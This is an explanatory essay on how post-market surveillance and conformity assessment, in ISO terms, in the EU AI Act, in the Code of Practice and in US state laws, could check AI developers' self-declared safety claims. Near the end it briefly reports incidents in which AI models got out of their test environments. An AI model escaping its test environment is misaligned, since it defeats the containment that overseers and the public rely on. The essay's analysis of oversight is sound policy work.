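# Post-market surveillance as a check on AI developers' self-declared safety claims

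## Declarations, certificates and checks after sale

A declaration of conformity is a supplier's own statement that its product meets a stated set of requirements. Post-market surveillance is all the checking done after the product's release, whoever does it. Declarations need surveillance because a supplier risks little by making a false statement that nobody ever tests. AI developers now make similar statements about their models, for instance that a model is acceptably safe or that it stays below some level of dangerous capability. Makers and inspectors of electrical goods, cars, medicines and medical devices have worked for decades on how far to believe such statements, and their vocabulary distinguishes several things that people confuse in ordinary speech.

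The CE mark on a phone charger sold in Europe is the manufacturer's own statement that the charger meets the European rules for such products. For an ordinary charger, no outside laboratory has to examine the design and no official has to approve it before sale. The mark mainly shows that a company has taken legal responsibility for a claim. It doesn't show who tested the charger, how many units were tested, or whether anyone has since taken one off a shelf and opened it up. A mark from an independent testing house would also show that someone other than the manufacturer looked at evidence and reached a decision. Even then, the buyer could not tell from the mark alone whether the ten-thousandth charger off the line matches the first.

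People accept marks anyway, with good reason. *The Conformity Assessment Toolbox*, a handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), describes products and services as "like promises". A buyer who can rely on someone else's test report or certificate does not have to test the goods, which most buyers of chargers couldn't do.

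### The sequence behind a mark

Much of the international vocabulary comes from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. ISO created it in 1970 to write the standards in this field and to advise ISO's Council on policy. CASCO does not assess products itself, as the Japanese Standards Association notes in a briefing on the committee's work, *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026). It works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to write rules for others to use, which make up the ISO/IEC 17000 series. ISO/IEC 17000 contains the definitions, ISO/IEC 17050 covers suppliers' declarations, and ISO/IEC 17067 covers schemes, which are sets of rules for carrying out assessments.

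ISO (2025) brought most of this together in a draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, which takes its definitions from ISO/IEC 17000:2020. In the draft, conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, service, person, organisation or claim. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether as exact as a voltage limit or as loose as "safe to use", and it is easier to declare conformity with a loose requirement.

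The assessment follows a fixed sequence. The first step is selection, in which someone chooses the standard to test the charger against and picks the units to test. The next is determination, which means gathering facts by testing, inspection, audit or some other method. In review, someone asks whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient. Someone then decides whether the charger has been shown to meet the requirements. ISO calls this decision the defining activity of the process. If the decision is positive, the next step is attestation, which means issuing a statement based on that decision. Some schemes also include surveillance, which repeats some of these steps to keep the statement valid.

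A test result applies only to the items tested, but the statement of conformity can cover the entire object, including every unit that nobody tested. For example, a laboratory may have measured five chargers while the statement covers a million. Confidence in the untested chargers depends on the judgment of whoever reviewed the results and made the decision, and on any surveillance afterwards. ISO adds that the statement conveys assurance but does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

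### Who tests and who decides

ISO sorts all these activities by who performs them and their interest in the object being assessed. First-party activity is the work of whoever provides the object, or of the object itself if it is a person or an organisation. Second-party activity is the work of someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a retailer that inspects chargers before stocking them. Third-party activity is the work of a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

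A declaration is a first-party attestation. Certification is a third-party attestation about something such as a product, process or person. Accreditation is a third-party attestation about an assessor, such as a laboratory or certification body, confirming that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Second-party attestation has no name of its own.

The terms "self-declared" and "certified" describe who reviewed the evidence, took the decision and signed the statement, but they do not establish who tested the charger. In ISO's table of typical arrangements, a declaration can rest on tests by anyone, including an independent laboratory, while a product certificate can rest on tests that the manufacturer ran.

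ISO counts work by an external body as first-party if that body acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control. Its example is a consultant who carries out a company's internal audits. By this definition, an AI company that hires a firm to probe its model, and controls what the firm tests and reports, has commissioned first-party work. The criterion is control, not payment alone, since certification bodies also have paying clients. When software alone does the checking, ISO attributes the activity to whoever created the tool or is responsible for its use.

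More surprisingly, ISO's examples of second parties include regulatory authorities that enforce laws protecting consumers and the public, alongside consumer advocacy groups and government purchasing organisations. This is apparently because such an authority represents users and shares their interest in the product. An inspector who buys a charger and tests it for the state is then a second party. In discussions of AI, "third-party assessment" usually has a looser meaning: any examination by a body independent of the developer, including a government institute that tests models. In ISO's terms, the same institute may well be a second party. The label matters little as long as readers don't confuse the two meanings.

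### What a declaration has to contain

ISO (2004) set out the general requirements for a supplier's declaration in ISO/IEC 17050-1. The six-page standard applies to every sector, and the 2004 edition is still current. According to a seller's summary of the standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment*, the declaration needs a unique identification, the issuer's name and contact details, and a description of the object. The text that ISO (2010) lists for the European edition also has clauses on the declaration's form, accessibility and continuing validity, and on marking the product.

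The companion part, ISO/IEC 17050-2, covers the documentation that substantiates the declaration (ISO, 2004). For a charger, this would probably include test reports and circuit drawings.

Because both parts apply to any object and any requirement, they cannot specify how much evidence is enough. The law, a contract or the technical standard that the supplier claims to meet has to set that. A declaration can meet every formal requirement and still be false. Its practical use to a sceptic is that it names somebody to hold responsible and implies that there is a file to ask for, though whether the sceptic has any right to see the file depends on local law.

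### Four kinds of checking after release

The word "surveillance" causes real trouble here, because at least four different activities go by that name or near it.

ISO defines surveillance as the systematic repetition of assessment "as a basis for maintaining the validity of the statement of conformity". If the charger has a certificate, surveillance could mean that the certification body takes new units off the production line every spring to check whether the certificate should stand. The definition doesn't require an outsider to do this, so a product "under surveillance" may be checked only by its own maker. A scheme owner (the body that writes and maintains a scheme's rules) may assign the repeat checks to the supplier. In one of ISO's invented examples, the operator of a boat dock audits its own quality management system every year and then issues a new declaration.

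Public authorities carry out market surveillance. An inspector buys the charger in a shop, or stops a container of chargers at the border, and tests for compliance with the law. The authority does not maintain a certificate or need an agreement with the manufacturer. It can also act against products whose statements are false or missing, which a certification scheme is not designed to do because it works with a list of clients.

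In post-market monitoring, the supplier tracks its own product in use by counting returns, reading complaints, and testing returned units. The supplier has better access to this information than any outsider, but it also has the most to lose from what it might find.

Incident reporting starts from an event, such as a charger catching fire. The household tells the shop or the fire service, and a report reaches the manufacturer or an authority. Reports are cheap to collect because nobody has to choose a sample, but they depend on harm occurring and somebody tracing it to the product. A charger with insulation thinner than the standard requires has a nonconformity, a failure to fulfil a specified requirement, from the day it leaves the factory, but it may never hurt anyone and so never lead to a report. A lack of incident reports is therefore rather weak evidence that a declaration was true.

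Post-market surveillance in the broad sense covers all four when they take place after release, and each informs the others. A cluster of incident reports, for example, gives an inspector an obvious reason to buy the product and check it. But different people are in charge of them, and they produce different evidence. A sentence such as "the product is subject to ongoing surveillance" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which of the four the writer meant.

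### How much surveillance ISO asks for

The revision of ISO/IEC 17067 extends the standard from product certification to every kind of conformity assessment, including declarations, but the final edition does not appear to have been published yet. ISO circulated the June 2025 draft as subject to change, and voting on it closed on 24 October 2025. In June 2026 ISO listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, due to replace the 2013 edition. The Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *naSRPS EN ISO/IEC 17067:2023*, gives 30 September 2026 for the next stage, and a European listing of the draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), gives a publication date of 3 March 2027.

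The draft is unusually frank for a standards document about the purpose of surveillance. It says the chosen activities should be enough to keep the statement valid and to "counteract pressures or incentives to not fulfil specified requirements". This treats surveillance as a deterrent, on the assumption that a supplier who met the requirements on the day of the test may have reasons to stop meeting them afterwards, and that repeated checks should outweigh those reasons.

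A scheme can restrict surveillance to avoid paying for assurance that nobody needs, and ISO remarks that the balance between assurance and cost can determine whether anyone uses the scheme. This is realistic, but some scheme owners may have a commercial reason to set the level of checking low. The owner can be a government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself, and the last two want their scheme to attract users.

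ISO gives the scheme owner a list of things to weigh:

- the nature of the object;
- the probability of nonconformities, and their consequences;
- which requirements deserve most attention, judged by risk;
- whether the supplier's track record or risk profile should count, and how much;
- whether checks happen at intervals or continuously, for example by automated monitoring.

Surveillance is needed where the object can change significantly over time, where production continues, or where a supplier keeps using a mark. The scheme should also set how far a supplier may modify the object before it needs reassessment. This is a minor clause about component substitutions for a charger, but it could be most of the problem for software updated every few weeks. CASCO has a joint working group on AI systems with SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence. According to JSA, the group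 is basing a guide to AI assessment schemes, ISO/IEC 42007, on the revised 17067. The plan is to combine certification of the product with certification of the management system behind it, because AI systems keep learning and changing.

A few provisions are meant to make the checks harder to game. Surveillance can include unannounced visits. A scheme owner can also re-examine the certification bodies' work so that they stay attentive, and can keep the timing and method confidential.

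The draft gives no figure for how much surveillance a scheme needs. It says each scheme should state what the surveillance activities are, who performs them, and where, when, how and how often, but it leaves the answers to the scheme owner and refers to other statistical standards for sampling. A natural measure for comparing schemes is surveillance intensity, the probability of finding a false declaration within a stated period. This is the product of coverage, the probability that anyone tests a given product in that period, and sensitivity, the probability that the test reveals an existing nonconformity. If inspectors test one charger model in twenty each year, and their test reveals four faults in five, the intensity is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4% a year. A scheme at 4% and a scheme at 80% could both follow the draft, which is only guidance. It uses "should" and "can" throughout and avoids "shall",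 the word ISO uses to mark a requirement.

### Certification schemes, by where the samples come from

ISO describes seven example schemes for certifying products, numbered 1a to 6. All include the initial testing, review, decision and certificate. They differ in what happens later, especially in where the certification body gets its samples.

| Scheme type | Samples after the first certificate | Other surveillance |
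|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate is for the product type, on the evidence of one or more samples | None |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers one whole batch | None |
| 2 | The open market | None |
| 3 | The factory | Assessment of the production process |
| 4 | The factory, the market or both | Assessment of the production process |
| 5 | The factory, the market or both | Assessment of the production process, audit of the management system, or both |
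| 6 (services and processes) | No routine product samples | Audit of the management system and assessment of the service or process |

Type 1a certification can mislead buyers. The certification body examines a few chargers and issues a certificate for the type, but its attestation does not cover units made later. The body may let the manufacturer use the certificate as a basis for declaring that later units conform, in which case anyone who buys one of those units is relying on the manufacturer's declaration. Type 1b avoids this by covering only one batch, of which the body may test any share, up to the whole batch.

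Type 2 comes closest to what a public inspector does, since the samples come from the market. ISO says market sampling can detect the effects of distribution on the product, but warns that the resources required "can be extensive" and that corrective measures for a serious nonconformity may be limited because the goods have already been distributed. Chargers, for example, would have to be found in thousands of homes. This last problem arises when goods leave the supplier's control. A company that runs software on its own servers can still alter it or switch it off, but one that has let customers download a copy is in much the same position as the charger maker.

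Sampling at the factory, as in type 3, may by contrast catch a serious fault before the goods spread, but it doesn't show what happens to them in transit or storage. Type 4 allows sampling from both the factory and the market, which duplicates some effort when distribution doesn't harm the product. Type 5 adds the option of auditing the management system and lets the scheme vary how much it uses each check. ISO calls the published model for type 5 "often used and well-tried", but it doesn't say how often samples fail under any type, so its list doesn't rank the types by results.

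### Declarations with any surveillance, or none

No comparable list of types exists for declarations. ISO says that a scheme based on declarations can include any sampling, any testing and "any type of surveillance activities", and its worked examples differ in their use of surveillance. In one, a manufacturer declares the recycled content of a product, and the scheme includes surveillance of that claim. In another, a company buys a material under a contract that requires declarations from the supplier. The contract does not mention surveillance, but it sets how often the supplier must repeat the whole process. A third scheme covers claims about carbon emissions and has no surveillance, only a new verification and a new declaration each year.

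ISO's summary table, however, lists "No" under surveillance for self-declaration and describes the declaration as valid only when it is issued. This is hard to reconcile with the examples and with the clause on continuing validity in ISO/IEC 17050-1. Most likely, the table records what is typical and the examples show what is possible. If so, the typical declaration covers only the time of issue, and any later checking will come from outside the scheme, through an authority, a suspicious customer, or the supplier's own interest in its returns.

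The table has the same two entries for outside checks of claims. ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. It holds that both apply only to one point in time, so a scheme can omit surveillance. A developer's claim that its model is acceptably safe could be verified or validated by an independent body, but by ISO's account even a careful confirmation made in March would apply only to March.

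### When to accept a declaration

Governments that write product rules have to choose between accepting a supplier's own declaration of compliance and requiring a third party to check it. The usual rule of thumb appears in *Conformity Assessment Supports Compliance at Market Entry*, a leaflet from CLASP, which works on appliance energy efficiency. It advises governments to accept a supplier's declaration where the risk of non-compliance is low and well-resourced market surveillance is in place, and to require third-party testing and certification where the risk associated with non-compliance is high and resources for market surveillance are limited.

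A regulator can check products before sale or after it, and if it accepts suppliers' declarations, it needs inspectors who will find the false ones. CLASP presents declarations as the quicker and more flexible route to a single market, and third-party certificates as quicker for a supplier entering several markets. It also asserts that independent testing and certification typically lead to much higher compliance rates and can reduce the investment needed for market surveillance. The leaflet gives no figures for this, so inspection records are needed to judge how declared products fare when tested. For poorer importing countries, CLASP suggests checks at the port of origin, often at the importer's expense. It also recommends product databases, which cost little and give inspectors a list of products on sale to sample from.

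The rule has gaps as a practical guide. "Well resourced" has no threshold, so a ministry with six inspectors can claim to satisfy it. Two of the conditions are circular, since regulators are to use declarations where "self-declaration is sufficient" and third parties where "independent assessment is necessary". The rule also covers only two of the four combinations of product risk and inspection resources, so it gives no guidance to a regulator with a high-risk product and a large inspection budget.

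CLASP also uses "risk" in two senses. For declarations it refers to the risk *of* non-compliance, which is a probability, but for third-party assessment it refers to the risk *associated with* non-compliance, which reads more naturally as the resulting damage. ISO lists both probability and consequences as factors, and one can be low while the other is high. A product that almost never fails but does enormous harm when it does would meet CLASP's risk conditions both for accepting the supplier's declaration and for using third-party assessment instead. Regulators in CLASP's own field would seldom notice the conflict, because the usual consequence of a false label there is a higher electricity bill.

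## What AI developers declare, and who may check it by law

The supplier's declaration came to AI in 2018, when Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed in *FactSheets* that companies selling AI services should issue something like the statement behind a charger's CE mark. The document would set out a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins, and report tests of the whole service as customers receive it, not only of the model inside. Suppliers would publish it voluntarily for their customers to examine, and the proposal did not include an inspector.

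Developers of large models now publish documents that do a similar job. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. A safety framework sets out what the developer will do if its models become dangerously capable. Both contain some claims that an outsider could check in an afternoon and others that nobody could refute, so it helps to sort the claims before asking who has the right to check them.

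### Four kinds of claim

A measured value is the easiest kind of claim to test, at least in principle. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure matters for safety because a company whose models do much of their own development may have fewer people in a position to notice a problem. Someone could show the figure was false by rating a sample of the same work by the same definition and getting a clearly different share. But Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, and nobody outside the company can repeat it because the records are internal.

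A claim that a model stays below some threshold is harder to test. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. It also conceded that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". One clear case of the model enabling someone to make such a weapon would refute the claim. Nobody can responsibly test for that directly, so testers use harmless stand-ins. The developer and a critic can then agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

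Promises about process concern the developer's conduct. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026 and relies on Risk Reports that the company commits to producing. A missing report would break that promise, and an outsider could notice it without access to a model. However, the company can change its promises, and once it withdraws one, critics can object but can no longer catch the company breaking it. Version 3.0, for example, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were lacking.

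Developers also give a general assurance that a system is acceptably safe. Those that follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must decide before release whether a model's risks are "acceptable", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories, so a release by one of them implies such an assurance even if the public never reads it. A disaster traceable to the model would be strong evidence against the assurance, though the developer could still reply that the risk had been small and the disaster was bad luck. Without a disaster, a critic has to challenge the measurements, thresholds and promises that support the assurance.

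### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The European Union's AI Act extends CE marking to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked.

High-risk systems come in two groups. The first is AI that is itself a product, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law for that product already requires a third party to assess it. The second is AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections. A program that ranks job applicants for employers belongs to the second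 group.

Article 43 determines who assesses the system before sale.

| High-risk system | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied European harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | Internal control |
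| AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name (the provider) assesses compliance itself. It verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system complies, and checks that the design process and post-market monitoring arrangements match the documentation. One company can therefore carry out every step in ISO's sequence, from selection to attestation.

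Under Annex VII, a notified body (a certification body that a member state has designated for this work) assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It has full access to the training, validation and test data where needed. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

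A system that passes receives a certificate valid for up to four years for Annex III uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. The notified body then audits the provider's quality management periodically, though Annex VII sets no interval between audits. It may test the system again during an audit but doesn't have to, so much of this surveillance could consist of reading the provider's procedures.

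Only the maker assesses the applicant-ranking program, and the same is true of software that scores borrowers, marks exams or sorts asylum claims. CLASP's rule of thumb was to accept a supplier's declaration where risk is low and inspectors are well resourced. EU legislators have accepted such declarations for most of the uses they call high-risk, so checking them depends almost entirely on the inspectors. The Commission, the EU's executive, can later move these uses to Annex VII, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

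Updates complicate both routes. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the provider described in advance don't count. This seems a reasonable way to avoid frequent reassessment, but it gives the provider a reason to describe future changes broadly.

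### What the provider signs

Article 47 requires a signed declaration of conformity for each high-risk system. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, names any standards and notified body involved, and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The provider must keep it for ten years, give the authorities a copy on request, and keep it up to date. The duty to update goes further than ISO's table of typical arrangements, in which a declaration is valid only at the time of issue.

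For most Annex III uses, a copy of the declaration also goes into an EU database that anyone can read. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database, where providers do not enter the declaration. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. In all cases, the technical documentation behind a declaration stays with the provider and the authorities, so a rejected job applicant could read the declaration but not the evidence supporting it.

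The declaration contains several kinds of claim. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and suit the system's purpose. Suppose the maker of the ranking program sets a limit of five percentage points on the gap between its shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women, and measures a gap of three. An inspector with suitable data could repeat that measurement. The same article also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, a general assurance that no measurement can settle. Unless a harmonised standard fixes the metric and the limit, the provider has considerable freedom to choose both.

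### Declaring that the rules don't apply

A provider can avoid all this by concluding that its system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, and lists four situations that can qualify: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. Software that only files applications by job title would probably qualify, but a program that ranks the applicants probably would not, even if its maker says a recruiter always makes the final decision.

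The provider makes this judgment alone. It documents its reasons and registers the system in the EU database, listing the exemption it relies on and a short summary of why it applies. Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt the classification must evaluate it, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The registration duty is useful because it gives inspectors a list of the claims they might want to sample. It doesn't help them find providers that didn't realise their product fell under Annex III, or that knew and chose not to disclose it.

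### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still complies. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, hold much of the necessary information. The maker of the ranking program can see its rankings but not whom employers interviewed and hired. The monitoring duty also excludes the sensitive operational data of police forces that use AI.

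The provider writes a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation. The original Act called for binding rules with a template for the plan by February 2026. The amended text replaces these with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use it before their duties begin.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases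 the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. An authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures.

These deadlines suit failures that somebody notices. If the ranking program marks women down, the breach of anti-discrimination law counts as a serious incident, but each applicant sees only her own rejection. Somebody would have to compare thousands of decisions to detect the bias, and the provider has little reason to hurry.

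### What inspectors may demand

National market surveillance authorities check the declarations. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. An authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, which also applies to AI systems, lets inspectors acquire samples under a cover identity. For AI software, this could mean opening an ordinary customer account, which would help an inspector examine the version customers use.

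Anyone can give an authority reason to investigate by filing a complaint. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can ask the authority to organise technical testing if the documents aren't enough to establish whether a breach occurred. If the authority finds that a system is non-compliant, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 82 also allows action against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, so a true declaration doesn't fully protect the provider.

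A missing or incorrectly drawn-up declaration is a breach in itself under Article 83. An authority can find one with little more than a look at the database, but it has to test a system to find out whether a declaration is false, and none of these articles sets how many systems it must test each year. Member states must give their authorities adequate staff and report on those resources every two years, but "adequate" is as open to interpretation as CLASP's "well resourced".

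The Omnibus moved some of this work from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under Article 75, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot whose maker also developed its model would normally fall to the AI Office. The ranking program would stay with a national authority if its maker had built it on someone else's model. If that authority couldn't get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply what it considered relevant.

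For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access and explanations, appoint outside experts and require companies to preserve data. If such a system needs third-party assessment before sale, the Office is also responsible for that assessment and delegates it to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays but doesn't choose the assessor, which removes one common worry about certification. However, the Commission then oversees both the certificate and any later search for faults in it.

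### When the high-risk duties start

Few of these provisions apply to anything yet. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay was meant to allow the necessary standards and support to be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Without those standards, a provider of biometric AI must use a notified body.

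The rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed, but the articles on declarations, monitoring and incident reports have not. Since those articles concern high-risk systems, in practice nobody seems to have to sign an Article 47 declaration before December 2027.

The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A ranking program released in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while an identical one released a month later would need a declaration. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

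### The Code of Practice and Measure 3.5

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Providers of these models must write technical documentation for the authorities, but they don't issue a declaration of conformity or need a notified body. Providers of models that carry "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

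The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can reject that argument, whereas AI developers usually make the final decision on their own threshold claims.

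Most large developers turn to the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, for details. It is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Independent experts wrote its safety chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

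Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the developer judges the risks acceptable. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This requirement is valuable because it makes the developer state in advance what would count against its own assurance. A signatory updates the report when it has grounds to think the reasoning has weakened, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The full report goes to the AI Office, so outside critics may never learn which conditions the developer named.

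Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories gather information after release on what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers can also use the results to decide how widely to release a model. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, cites the Code's example of starting with registered users and widening access only after monitoring has gone well.

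The measure also requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought (the reasoning written before an answer) where these exist, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then test what the model can do and, separately, how well its safeguards work. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also agree not to retaliate over published findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

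Such evaluators could be independent under ISO's criterion of control, since they choose their tests and can publish the results. But the developer selects them by criteria that it writes and publishes, and it initially decides how many are adequate. It can also go without them for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

A separate provision, Appendix 3.5, requires developers to include independent evaluators in the evaluations themselves. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Few qualified evaluators are available, so the second exemption could apply widely.

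### The Commission's powers, and their first use

Until August 2026 the Commission had no power to enforce any of this. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how the Commission depended on developers to offer access to their models. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

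Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Article 91 lets it request documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts. Under Article 93 it can then demand safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

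KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Office was preparing to add 38 people as enforcement began and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel may matter more than the extra staff for checking promises about process, since employees are most likely to know that a company has skipped a step.

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, which is very close to the subject matter of Measure 3.5. Another set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Arab 48 instead links the 30-odd companies with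 safety and security. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific about why those companies received requests, but the number of developers facing safety questions remains unclear. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

The requests followed incidents in which AI models had got out of their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, and was in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Doing its own testing would be a real change, because a regulator that can only read documents relies largely on the developer's choice of tests. The incidents point to a gap in the law. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market.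 The Commission can ask how a developer secures a model that is already on the market, but its authority over an unreleased model under test is much less clear.

The safety measures reported up to early December 2026 consisted only of requests and replies. On 2 December a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect, and the Commission immediately questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) makes clear that it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The inspectors have powers over general-purpose models, but there is still no public example of the Commission using them to test a developer's safety claim.

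### Duties in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

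SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This addresses false safety claims more directly than most of the European rules do. The state's attorney general can sue over a violation, but the law does not set up official model testing, so a case would probably have to start with a whistleblower or an incident.

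New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services is responsible for oversight.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. Under it, the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are promises about process, and no court can enforce them. Even the external audit could be first-party work by ISO's criterion of control.

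## How much confidence a clean surveillance record gives

A phone charger has been on sale for a year, and nobody has found anything wrong with it. Whether that is good evidence for the manufacturer's declaration depends on the surveillance intensity, d:

d = coverage × sensitivity

In the earlier charger example, surveillance has a 4% chance of catching a false declaration each year, so a false declaration has a 96% chance of ending the year with a clean record. If we assume for simplicity that a product that meets the requirements never fails a test, a true declaration is certain to end the year with a clean record. Because the two chances are so close, a clean record is only weak evidence that a declaration is true.

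### Confidence before and after a clean year

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. Let P be a buyer's confidence, before any checks, that the declaration is true. A clean record can come about because the declaration is true, which has probability P, or because it is false and the inspectors missed it, which has probability (1 − P)(1 − d). The buyer's confidence after a clean year is the first of these as a share of the total:

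P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − d))

Take 1,000 declarations, of which 800 are true, so that P is 0.8.

| Surveillance intensity d | False declarations caught, of 200 | Clean records left | Share of clean records that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 996 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 8 | 992 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 900 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 810 | 0.99 |

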